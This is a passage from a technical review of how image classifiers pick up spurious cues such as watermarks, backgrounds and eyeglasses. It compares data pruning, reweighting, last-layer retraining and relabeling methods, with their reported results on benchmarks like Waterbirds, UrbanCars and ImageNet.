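Auto-D3M, the last row of the table, needs no labels for the cue. For each class, it puts TRAK scores into a matrix with one row per validation image and one column per training image. It then finds the direction in which the rows vary most and splits the validation images in two along it. The idea is that if a network learns to recognize some tench (a kind of fish) from one set of training images and other tench from another set, the two kinds of tench probably differ in some visible way. The method then applies D3M, using the two sets of validation images as the groups.

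On the age data, this worked as well as using the true groups. On MultiNLI, however, Jain and colleagues looked for a direction that separated sentences with negation from those without it, so the result there still depended on knowing the cue.

They also examined seven ImageNet classes and reported results for four. For D3M, a person sorted the images into groups after seeing the results of the automatic split. The table shows worst-group accuracy within each class. The last column shows accuracy over all 1,000 classes after D3M, which was 63.97% before.

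| Class | Difference between the groups | Standard training | D3M | Auto-D3M | Overall accuracy with D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | Red coat | 22.6% | 52.4% | 39.3% | 63.71% |
| Tench | Person in the picture | 78.1% | 86.9% | 80.0% | 63.84% |
| Cauliflower | Cooked or not | 63.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 63.70% |
| Strawberry | On a plate or not | 35.6% | 51.9% | 50.5% | 63.88% |

By the definitions used here, only the person and the plate are spurious cues. A wolf's coat is part of the wolf, and cooked cauliflower is still cauliflower, so in those two classes D3M helped with unusual-looking objects rather than with a shortcut.

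The 0.27-point fall in overall accuracy amounts to 135 of the 50,000 test images. The cleaned class has only 50 test images, and even the red wolves gained fewer than 15. Most of the fall may be chance variation between training runs, but some of it could plausibly be real, because D3M scored the training images only for their effect on the target class. Park and colleagues observed that the training images with the most negative scores nearly always belong to a different class from the test image. D3M may therefore have deleted pictures of similar animals, which would make a network more likely to label an animal "red wolf" whatever the color of its coat. Jain and colleagues do not report which classes lost images, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from this.

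### Hard images that carry the cue

Attribution scores suggest which images do harm but not why. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) studied the reason by planting a cue, a vertical line through the middle of 100 training images from one CIFAR-10 class (2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set). They then drew the line on all the test images of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

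The result depended on which 100 images had the line. Before adding the line, Mulchandani and Kim ranked the images by EL2N, the measure of difficulty described earlier. Almost no test images changed class when the line was on the 100 easiest images, but almost all did when it was on the 100 hardest. In between, reliance on the line rose at an increasing rate as the marked images got harder.

With the easy images, the network used the line early in training but later stopped. This makes sense because training changes a network mainly to correct its errors. Once the network can recognize a clearly visible car, also using the line hardly lowers its loss. If the car is blurred or half hidden, the line may be the easiest way to get the answer right. TRAK's formula reflects this through the factor $1 - p_i$, which shrinks as the network assigns a higher probability to the correct label.

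A similar test with text gave a less absolute result. Mulchandani and Kim removed all examples with negation words from MultiNLI, then added "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions. Accuracy on sentence pairs that contained "never" but weren't contradictions was 1.0% when they chose the hardest contradictions and 55.2% when they chose the easiest. Without the added word in training, it was 67.4%, so the easy examples also did some harm, though far less than the hard ones.

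The next experiment used a real cue, eyeglasses. A network learned to tell men from women in CelebA portraits, and only men wore glasses in the training set. According to the paper's appendix, this set had 2,500 men with glasses, 2,500 men without and 5,000 women without. The trained network often mistook women with glasses for men.

Deleting the hardest 10% of the pictures of men with glasses substantially raised accuracy on women with glasses, with no significant loss of overall accuracy. Deleting the easiest 97%, which would leave only about 75 of these pictures, brought no improvement. Mulchandani and Kim plot these accuracies as curves and don't give exact figures. They describe the 10% as 1% of the training set, but by the counts in the appendix it would be 250 of 10,000 images, or 2.5%.

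In the invented watermark example, the chance that a watermarked image belongs to the class depends only on how many such images remain. But in a real network, a few hard images can apparently maintain the shortcut by themselves, so deleting those few may weaken it more than deleting many easy ones.

Label errors could explain part of the result. A portrait of a woman with glasses mislabeled "male" would be among the hardest images in its class, and it would train the network to make the error that the test measures. Mulchandani and Kim do not separate such images from correctly labeled images of men who are hard to recognize.

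### Deleting hard images without knowing the cue

Selecting the hard images with glasses requires knowing that glasses are the cue. Mulchandani and Kim avoid this requirement by deleting the hardest images of every class, whether or not they contain a cue. They train a network for a few epochs, calculate each image's EL2N score, and remove the same share of each class so that harder classes do not lose a larger share. On the eyeglasses data, removing a small share also raised accuracy on women with glasses.

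They also tried the method on *Hard ImageNet*. They kept 59 pictures of dog sleds with few spurious cues and 100 random pictures of skis, and left the other 13 classes unchanged. Without pruning, the network often classified dog sleds as skis, presumably because it had learned from the ski pictures to associate snow and trees with skis. Deleting a small share of the hardest images reduced these errors.

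This is encouraging, but the network was a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet-1k, the source of these pictures. It had therefore probably seen many of the deleted images before, and the experiment measures only the effect of deleting them from the later training.

Whether the method is safe depends on how the cue affects difficulty. Suppose a class has 1,000 images, and a weak cue appears in 100 of them, spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest. Deleting the hardest 100 images removes about ten with the cue, the ones that do the most harm. If instead a strong cue appears in 950 images and makes them easy to classify, the 50 images without it will be among the hardest. Deleting the hardest 100 may then remove all 50, so that every remaining image has the cue.

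AFLite assumes nearly the opposite, that images are easy because they contain a cue. This is reasonable when the cue is strong, but if it is weak, the easiest images are mostly clear pictures of the object, and deleting them leaves the harmful images in place. The two approaches suit different kinds of cue. D3M relies on neither assumption because it estimates the effect of each image instead of inferring it from difficulty, but it needs validation groups in which the problem is visible.

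Someone who doesn't know the cue usually can't tell whether it is weak or strong, and a wrong guess can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, where the cue is strong, Dharmasiri and colleagues found that training on the easiest images gave far lower worst-group accuracy than training on a random selection.

In such cases, Mulchandani and Kim do use labels for the cue, and they delete the hardest examples only from the groups where the cue appears with its usual class. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.8% to 90.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.9% and average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.1%. For Waterbirds, they also deleted images until both classes were the same size, which may account for some of the gain.

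### Separate scores for the cue and the object

A single difficulty score mixes the difficulty of the cue with the difficulty of the object. An ordinary landbird on a water background scores high because of the water, even if the bird itself is easy to recognize. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, therefore train two networks to measure the two difficulties separately.

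The first network trains for a tenth of the usual time, because networks tend to learn simple cues first. After each epoch, images with a low loss get more weight, which strengthens the network's reliance on the cue. The second network trains with the logarithm of the first network's probabilities added to its own class scores.

Suppose the first network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 whenever an image contains water. For a waterbird on water, the combined prediction is nearly right before the second network has learned anything, and the loss is 0.05. For a waterbird on land, the first network gives the correct class a probability of 0.05, and the loss is 3.0. The second network can lower its loss mainly by learning to recognize the bird, which the first network missed.

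Each image's score is its average loss over the training of each network. Fazla and Hashemi use this as a cheap substitute for the *memorization score*:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{image } i \text{ correct} \mid i \in S) - P(\text{image } i \text{ correct} \mid i \notin S)$$

This score, another leave-one-out measure, is how much more often networks classify an image correctly if they have trained on it. Unusual images score high because training on the other images does little to help networks recognize them.

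The method then selects the images to keep:

1. Divide the images into two clusters according to their losses in the first network. High losses suggest that the usual cue is missing or misleading.
2. Take images from the high-loss cluster first, all of them if there is room.
3. Fill the remaining places from the other cluster. If the final set is at least 40% of the data, take the images with the easiest objects. If it is smaller, sample evenly from easy to hard, since a small set of only easy images would have too little variety.

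On the colored digits, Fazla and Hashemi always took the easiest objects because the scores varied too little for sampling evenly across them to be useful. In their main results on the other datasets, they kept 10% of the images and did not delete only hard objects.

The table gives worst-group accuracy. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and UrbanCars contains images of city and country cars on city and country backgrounds.

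| Training images | Waterbirds | Colored digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Hardest 10% by EL2N | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| 10%, all images without the usual cue and a random choice of the rest | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| 10% chosen by Fazla and Hashemi's method | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

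The fourth row uses the true labels for the cue, and the last row uses none. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars the two perform about equally well, so most of the benefit there seems to come from finding the images without the usual cue. The object scores add little there but may matter more for the digits, where combining them with the true groups gave 88.3%, compared with 71.7% for the random choice. However, results for the random choice varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 14 points.

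The share of images kept also matters. Waterbirds has 240 training images whose background doesn't match the bird, so a selection of about 480 images can contain equal numbers with and without the usual cue. UrbanCars has 400 such images out of 8,000, so a selection of about 800 can be balanced in the same way. When Fazla and Hashemi kept 80% of the images, worst-group accuracy was 83.7% on Waterbirds and 73.9% on UrbanCars, well below the results with 10%. Someone without labels for the cue would not know to keep 10%.

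Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. The papers' results on this dataset are also hard to compare because standard training gives a worst-group accuracy of 57.9% in Jain and colleagues' experiments, 74.8% in Mulchandani and Kim's and 81.2% in Fazla and Hashemi's. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on the starting point. Differences in the networks and training settings probably explain much of this variation. Jain and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and the others used a ResNet-50.

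### From small datasets to ImageNet

Apart from the four classes cleaned with D3M, all these results come from small datasets or small parts of larger ones. Fazla and Hashemi's datasets have between 1,800 and 53,000 images, and the eyeglasses experiment has 10,000. Computing the scores would not be the main obstacle on ImageNet. EL2N needs only a short training run, and training Fazla and Hashemi's two networks takes about 1.1 times as long in total as standard training. Training the final network also takes about as long as standard training, because they train it for ten times as many epochs when they keep a tenth of the images.

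A tenth of ImageNet would be about 128 images per class, which is probably too few to train a network from scratch. Fazla and Hashemi's networks started with features learned from all of ImageNet-1k, so they could do without most of a small dataset. Heavy pruning could also harm some classes more than others. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP* that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers.

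Each attempt at deletion also requires training a new network. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) found that continuing to train the old one without the harmful images, which would take less compute, did not work. After networks had learned a rare planted pattern, 70 more epochs without the marked images left their reliance on it about the same on all three datasets. Estimating how the parameters would differ without those images, and adjusting them to match, did not remove the shortcut either.

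The carton class would be a good test of selective deletion. If 42% of 1,300 carton images have the watermark, deleting every watermarked image would remove 546, while deleting only the hardest tenth of them would remove about 55 and keep 96% of the class. If the watermark behaves like the eyeglasses, those 55 could account for much of the shortcut. But the watermark may make even poorly visible boxes easy to classify. In that case EL2N would not identify the right 55, and finding them would require a score for the box alone or a direct estimate of each image's effect.

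## Reweighting and resampling when there is more than one shortcut

Most remedies so far deal with one cue at a time, but a training set can contain several. Pictures of cartons, for example, may have both a watermark and a typical background. If researchers balance the data for one cue, the other stays as predictive as before, and the network may rely on it more. This is a particular risk with methods that balance groups or reweight images, because they change how often each cue appears but don't change the images themselves.

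### Making the groups equal

The simplest way to break a known correlation is to delete images at random from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. In Waterbirds, the smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land, so 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 training images remain. Half the images of each kind of bird then have a water background, so the background no longer predicts the label. Group reweighting has the same aim but keeps all the images and draws those from small groups more often.

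*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared reweighting and resampling with directly minimizing the worst group's loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | CelebA, blond hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% |
| Deleting until groups are equal | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% |
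| Minimizing the worst group's loss | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

On the two image datasets, deletion did about as well as the more complicated method and took 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 39. Reweighting needed more care because, as Byrd and Lipton found, its benefit can fade if training goes on too long.

Standard training did far better here than in most other studies, probably because Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Labels for the cue therefore mattered more for choosing the settings than for training.

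### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the core features too. They trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird was on its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the ordinary test images but 94% when the same birds appeared on plain gray. The network could recognize the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. It was pretrained on ImageNet, which has many bird classes, so some of its ability to recognize birds may not have come from Waterbirds.

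Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) discards the last layer of a trained network and trains a new one on a small set with groups of equal size, usually taken from the validation data. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points on each.

They also tried DFR on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. With a last layer trained on intact ImageNet-9 images, the network recognized 92% of objects on a black background but only 86% on random backgrounds. Training the last layer on objects with random backgrounds improved both results. It also helped when the backgrounds were paintings, which were not used in training. Accuracy on intact images hardly fell when the training set also included them.

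The results for texture were weaker. The table compares retraining the last layer on Stylized-ImageNet with training the whole network on it. The second column shows how often the network classified images by shape rather than texture when the two conflicted.

| Training images and layers trained | Shape chosen | Ordinary accuracy | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all layers | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
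| Stylized, all layers | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Both, all layers | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| Stylized, last layer only | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| Both, last layer only | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |

With both kinds of image, the new last layer achieved most of the gain on ImageNet-R but only about a sixth of the gain on ImageNet-C. The rest apparently requires better features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that a network can discard useful information before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on features selected from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

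### Learning from an early network's mistakes

DFR and group balancing require labels for the cue. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a network's mistakes instead. They train a network for a limited number of epochs and collect the training images it gets wrong in an error set $E$. They then train a second network with the loss

$$L = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

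where $\lambda$ is how many times each image in the error set counts. The idea is that the first network quickly learns the shortcut, so its mistakes are mostly images where the cue is misleading.

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. This group made up 19% of the error set but only 1.2% of the training data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by 4.0 and 7.6 points, respectively.

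Just Train Twice still needs some cue labels for choosing $\lambda$ and the length of the first training run. When Liu and colleagues chose both by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 62.5%, but 119 labeled validation images were enough to choose them well.

It is uncertain how much the error set adds to careful tuning. When Idrissi and colleagues extensively tuned both Just Train Twice and standard training, they scored 85.6% and 85.5% on Waterbirds, respectively. On average over four datasets, Just Train Twice did worse than giving the classes equal weight. Some of the error set's benefit may come from class balance, since waterbirds are the rarer class and the set also contains many waterbirds on water. When Liu and colleagues removed those images, worst-group accuracy fell by six points.

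*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains its two networks at the same time. It observed that a cue does harm only if it is easier to learn than the object. In its experiment with colored digits, color and digit matched 99% of the time. A network trained to recognize the digits was only 50.3% accurate once the colors were unrelated to the digits, but a network trained to name the colors was almost perfect.

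The first network is meant to learn the shortcut. If $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct label, its loss is

$$\frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies an image's influence on the network by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, the factor is 0.93 for an image with $p = 0.9$ and 0.20 for one with $p = 0.1$. The network therefore concentrates on images it already finds easy, most of which have the usual cue. The second network gives each image the weight

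$$W = \frac{\ell_1}{\ell_1 + \ell_2}$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the two networks' ordinary losses on the image. If a digit in an unusual color has losses of 3 and 1, its weight is 0.75. A digit in its usual color with losses of 0.05 and 0.5 has a weight of only 0.09.

When 99.5% of the digits had their usual color, this raised accuracy on digits with unrelated colors from 35.3% to 63.4%. REPAIR reached 56.4% and minimizing the worst group's loss reached 59.7%, although both used color labels.

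### Images that a very small network can solve

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, assume that a very simple solution to a hard problem is probably a shortcut. They first train a network too small to recognize objects well, with a single layer of four filters. A much larger network then trains with weights of

$$w_i = 1 - p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the small network gives to the correct label. An image with $p_i = 0.98$ gets a weight of 0.02, and one with $p_i = 0.55$ gets 0.45.

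They tested this on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, planting a cue in 30% of the training images of each class. One cue was a short red or blue line in the corner, and the other was faint noise across the whole image. After standard training, the large network did badly on test images with the other class's cue. With the small network's weights, it did almost as well on these images as on those without a cue.

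The size of the first network matters. Using only the weights that a small network gave to the images, a simple classifier identified which images contained the line with 91.5% accuracy. With weights from a full-size network, its accuracy was 70.0%, no better than always answering "no cue". Even the small network helped less on easy pairs such as frogs and ships, perhaps because it could learn something about the objects themselves. Dagaev and colleagues know of no procedure that guarantees the right size, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes differ greatly in difficulty.

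### Two cues in UrbanCars

Li and colleagues made UrbanCars to study several cues together. Each image is a composite with a car in the center and another object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. The background may be urban (e.g. an alley) or rural (e.g. a forest road), and so may the object (e.g. a fire hydrant or a cow). Each class has 4,000 training images. Each cue matches the label 95% of the time, independently of the other, which gives the following groups.

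| Background | Object | Share | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% | 3,610 |
| Misleads | Matches | 4.75% | 190 |
| Matches | Misleads | 4.75% | 190 |
| Misleads | Misleads | 0.25% | 10 |

The next table gives results for a ResNet-50. The last three columns show how many points accuracy drops when one or both cues mislead, and a minus sign means accuracy rises.

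| Training | In-distribution accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Equal groups, both cues | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Equal groups, background only | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Equal groups, object only | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| DFR, both cues | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for 1 epoch | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
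| Just Train Twice, first network trained for 2 epochs | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 97.2% | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |

After standard training, the network was usually right when only one cue was misleading, because the other still matched the correct answer. When both were misleading, its accuracy was 28.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Balancing both cues removed most of this dependence but lowered in-distribution accuracy to 71.1%. The smallest groups have ten images each, so making the groups equal leaves 80 of the 8,000 images. The lack of data probably caused most of the lost accuracy, but Li and colleagues did not train on a random 80 images for comparison. Another method, which keeps all the images and treats each combination of cues as a separate domain, reached 89.0% with drops of at most 2.2 points.

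Balancing only the object had a worse side effect, cutting accuracy with a misleading background from about 82% to 33%. This method keeps 200 images for each combination of label and object, or 800 in total. The background still matches the label in about 760 of them, so it remains 95% predictive, while the object no longer predicts the label. The network also trains on only about 40 images with a misleading background instead of 400. But the smaller training set cannot be the whole explanation, because minimizing the worst group's loss, which deletes no images, also doubled the accuracy drop from misleading backgrounds when it used only object labels.

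DFR with labels for both cues still left a drop of 45.2 points. It may be able to reduce the drop further, because Li and colleagues retrained the last layer on the balanced set of 80 training images, and Kirichenko and colleagues had found that held-out images work considerably better.

### Why the early mistakes reveal only one cue

Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure don't use labels for either cue in training, but they also weakened one shortcut and strengthened the other. Li and colleagues traced this to the order in which a network learns the cues. They trained a network in the standard way and measured how often its predictions matched the car, the background and the object in validation images where all three were unrelated. After one epoch, 82.6% of the predictions matched the background and 60.6% matched the object. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%.

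The mistakes after one epoch are therefore mostly images with a misleading background. Giving these images more weight makes the background less predictive, but the object still matches the label in 95% of them. After two epochs, the network relies less on the background and more on the object, so more of its mistakes come from the object. As a result, the drop in the table is smaller for the background after one epoch and for the object after two. Training the first network for 40 to 60 epochs, as Liu and colleagues did on Waterbirds, gave nearly the same results as standard training.

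### When a cue helps by accident

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, worked out mathematically when weakening one cue makes another group worse. In this model, the object and each cue add evidence for or against the correct label, and the classifier is right if the total is positive:

$$M = s_{\text{object}} + \sum_{\text{matching cues}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading cues}} s_j$$

In one version, a cue that matches the label with probability $\rho$ has strength $s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, which is about 2.9 for the 95% cues in UrbanCars. Suppose the car has a strength of 2.5. The classifier is right if only the background misleads, because the total is 2.5 − 2.9 + 2.9 = 2.5, but wrong if both cues mislead, because the total is then 2.5 − 2.9 − 2.9 = −3.3.

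Suppose the researchers make the object beside the car uninformative, reducing its strength to zero. The total is then 2.5 − 2.9 = −0.4 for both groups. This is an improvement for the group where both cues mislead, but not enough to change the answer. The group where only the background misleads was classified correctly before and is now misclassified, because the matching object no longer helps. Alavi calls this a loss of accidental support.

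This fits the UrbanCars results quite well. When Li and colleagues balanced the object alone, accuracy fell from 82% to 33% on images where only the background was misleading, and rose from 29% to 31% on images where both cues were. The two groups ended up nearly equal, as if the object no longer mattered. Someone who looked only at worst-group accuracy would have seen a slight improvement.

Alavi proves that in this model, neutralizing more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy. Neutralizing all of them isn't always necessary, since the object only has to outweigh the cues that remain. The proof covers linear classifiers trained on images edited to make the chosen cues random. Deep networks trained on images with planted cues showed the same pattern. The proof does not account for the loss of training images when groups are made equal by deletion, so doing this could still lower worst-group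 accuracy.

### Three cues in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also tested remedies for three of ImageNet's cues: the carton watermark, texture and background. In the runs below, they retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50. The texture column gives the drop in accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet, and the background column gives the drop on ImageNet-9 when a random background replaces one from the same class.

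| Last layer retrained with | Ordinary accuracy | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap | Texture drop | Background drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 76.39% | −25.40 | +30 | 69.43 | 5.19 |
| Added watermarks | 76.32% | −5.78 | +14 | 69.31 | 5.34 |
| Style transfer | 75.94% | −25.93 | +36 | 63.99 | 5.66 |
| New backgrounds | 76.03% | −25.01 | +36 | 68.41 | 4.67 |
| Just Train Twice | 76.33% | −26.40 | +32 | 69.48 | 5.55 |
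| Learning from Failure | 76.35% | −26.19 | +36 | 69.34 | 5.61 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.25% | −6.18 | +10 | 61.00 | 3.82 |

Style transfer and new backgrounds each reduced the dependence it targeted but raised the Carton Gap from 30 to 36. The edited images suggest this happened because both methods weaken other evidence while leaving the watermark text as a reliable sign of a carton. Style transfer keeps outlines, so the strokes of the Chinese characters survive and sometimes stand out more than before. Replacing the background leaves the watermark in place because the watermark lies across the box.

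These side effects are much smaller than those in UrbanCars. A change from 30 to 36 amounts to three of the 50 carton images, and the change for Just Train Twice amounts to one. With new backgrounds, the IN-W Gap improved slightly.

These runs are also limited because they retrain only the last layer, which leaves the features fixed. When Li and colleagues trained whole networks, Just Train Twice had a smaller Carton Gap than standard training (+32 instead of +40) and a much smaller IN-W Gap (−15.7 instead of −26.6), but it relied more on the background. A network trained entirely on stylized images had a larger Carton Gap than standard training (+52) but a smaller IN-W Gap.

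### Last Layer Ensemble

The last row of the table is Li and colleagues' own remedy. Training one last layer on all the edited images together can work poorly, because an edit that weakens one cue may strengthen another. They therefore train four last layers on the same features, one each for original images, added watermarks, style transfer and new backgrounds. A further classifier estimates which of the four kinds an image most resembles. If $P(d \mid x)$ is its estimate for kind $d$ and $f_d(x)$ the scores from that kind's last layer, the final scores are roughly

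$$f(x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, f_d(x)$$

An image that looks like a painting thus gets its scores mainly from the layer trained on stylized images.

The ensemble reduced dependence on all three cues and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.14 points. A single last layer trained on all the edits achieved most of the improvement on watermarks, with an IN-W Gap of −6.71, but helped less with texture and background. Averaging the four layers left an IN-W Gap of −17.77, so choosing between them was important.

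This dependence on recognizing the edit also calls for caution, because the texture test uses the same kind of stylized images as the training. On ImageNet-R, which contains no style-transferred images, the drop in accuracy shrank by only 1.3 points. The watermark result also varied between networks. The ensemble cut the Carton Gap from 24 to 6 in a medium-sized vision transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, but only from 30 to 28 in the largest version.

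Li and colleagues trained the whole network on UrbanCars, and the ensemble reached 96.7% accuracy, with drops of 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. When they froze the features and trained only the last layers, the drop with both cues misleading was 43.3 points instead of 5.9. Full training might therefore improve the ImageNet results considerably too.

The method needs no labels showing which images contain a cue, but someone must know that the cue exists and how to edit it. Both were easy in UrbanCars because Li and colleagues had assembled the images themselves and had exact outlines of every car and object.

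### Later work on several cues

*GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) addresses several cues at once, using pairs of images that should have the same label but differ in something irrelevant, such as the background. It finds the directions in which a network's features differ most within the pairs and removes these directions before training a classifier, much as P-ClArC removes the direction of an artifact. On UrbanCars, combining pairs with different backgrounds and pairs with different objects gave higher worst-group accuracy than using either kind alone.

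Alavi's method, PEEL, also searches for the cues. It compares images the network misclassifies with those it classifies confidently, using language models to generate possible differences between them. It then tests which of the suggested edits change the network's scores and retrains the network on those edits. When Alavi supplied exact edits for each benchmark, PEEL selected the right ones and, on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, beat methods that use group labels. When other models had to generate the edits, PEEL improved on standard training in five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

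An automatic edit meant to change the background may also change the object. In simulations with a linear classifier and noise-free data, one such mistake among 1,000 training examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. Penalizing large parameters made the classifier more robust to these mistakes.

UrbanCars has only one task and two cues, both chosen by its makers. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticizes such benchmarks as too narrow and tests visual question-answering models on a broader range of spurious cues. The best model scored 37.9%.

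## Correcting ImageNet's labels

Deleting, reweighting and editing images all rely on the existing labels, while relabeling corrects the wrong ones, such as "tiger cat" on a picture of a tiger. Correcting every label in ImageNet would still leave the carton shortcut in place, because a carton with a factory watermark already has the right label and the shortcut comes from the watermark.

### One label for several objects

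Faulty labels and spurious cues occur together in pictures of several objects, because ImageNet gives each image only one label. If most pictures labeled "desktop computer" also show a monitor and a keyboard, the label is correct but incomplete, and a network can learn to predict the computer from the monitor.

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every mistake that a very large vision transformer made on 20,000 validation images and traced some to spurious correlations. The network predicted "desktop computer" for a picture of a desk, a monitor and a mouse with no computer. For another picture, it wrongly predicted "dishwasher". Eight of the ten most similar training images showed cluttered dishes with no machine in view, so the network had probably learned from such images to rely on the dishes. After correcting the labels, they attributed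 13.8% of the 378 remaining mistakes to spurious correlations and 64% to confusion between similar classes. These figures exclude images where a spurious cue led to the right answer.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, also examined networks' correct answers. They collected new labels for the validation set, called ReaL, by asking five people to judge each label that a group of networks had proposed. They then compared networks with a hypothetical unbiased classifier that knows all the valid labels of an image and picks one at random. If an image has four valid labels, this classifier matches the official one 25% of the time. For "desktop computer" it would score 29.9%, but two strong networks scored 71.1%.

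Beyer and colleagues conclude that networks exploit biases in the labeling. That is plausible, but search engines and human workers presumably favor pictures in which the named object is prominent. A network that names the most prominent object would then match the label more often than a random choice would, without using a shortcut. The pickelhaube images that Tsipras and colleagues examined are better evidence that networks exploit labeling biases, because their label often differs from the main object.

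Some classes differ only in name. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, point out that WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the images in both that class and the class "sunglasses" show sunglasses. Because the objects are the same, a network can do better than guessing between the two classes only by learning incidental differences between their photographs. Merging the classes would remove this incentive.

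### New labels for the validation set

The most thorough correction so far dates from August 2026. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, labeled all 50,000 validation images again and called the result ReImageNet. They worked in four steps:

1. They trained seven annotators and gave them the classes in 97 groups of related classes, so that nobody had to keep all 1,000 in mind.
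2. The annotators looked through the images of each class and wrote a definition that fit them. ImageNet's original workers had started from the definition.
3. They drew a box around each object that belongs to any of the 1,000 classes and that a person notices immediately. Software suggested boxes and listed the 20 most likely classes.
4. In a second round, which had not finished at the time of publication, they checked the images against the final definitions. This time the suggestions came from multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text.

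About 12% of the original labels were wrong. In 2,763 images, the annotators found a single class that differed from the label. In another 1,387, they found several classes but not the labeled one, and in 1,886 (3.8%) they found no ImageNet class. Overall, 33.3% of the images had several valid labels. Some errors are hard to see. One picture labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a similar snake, which the researchers confirmed by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah.

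The table gives accuracy on the original and corrected labels, excluding images with no valid class. The last column covers the 2,763 images whose only valid label differs from the original.

| Model | Type | Original labels | Corrected labels | Accuracy where the only valid label is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45.7% |
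| SigLIP2-g | Matches images with text | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 87.1% | 88.2% | 36.7% |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |

The multimodal language models gained 5 to 6 points and the supervised models at most 1.2. Part of the gain comes from more lenient scoring, since any valid label now counts as correct. But the models that score highest on the original labels score lowest on the images where those labels are wrong, as the last column shows.

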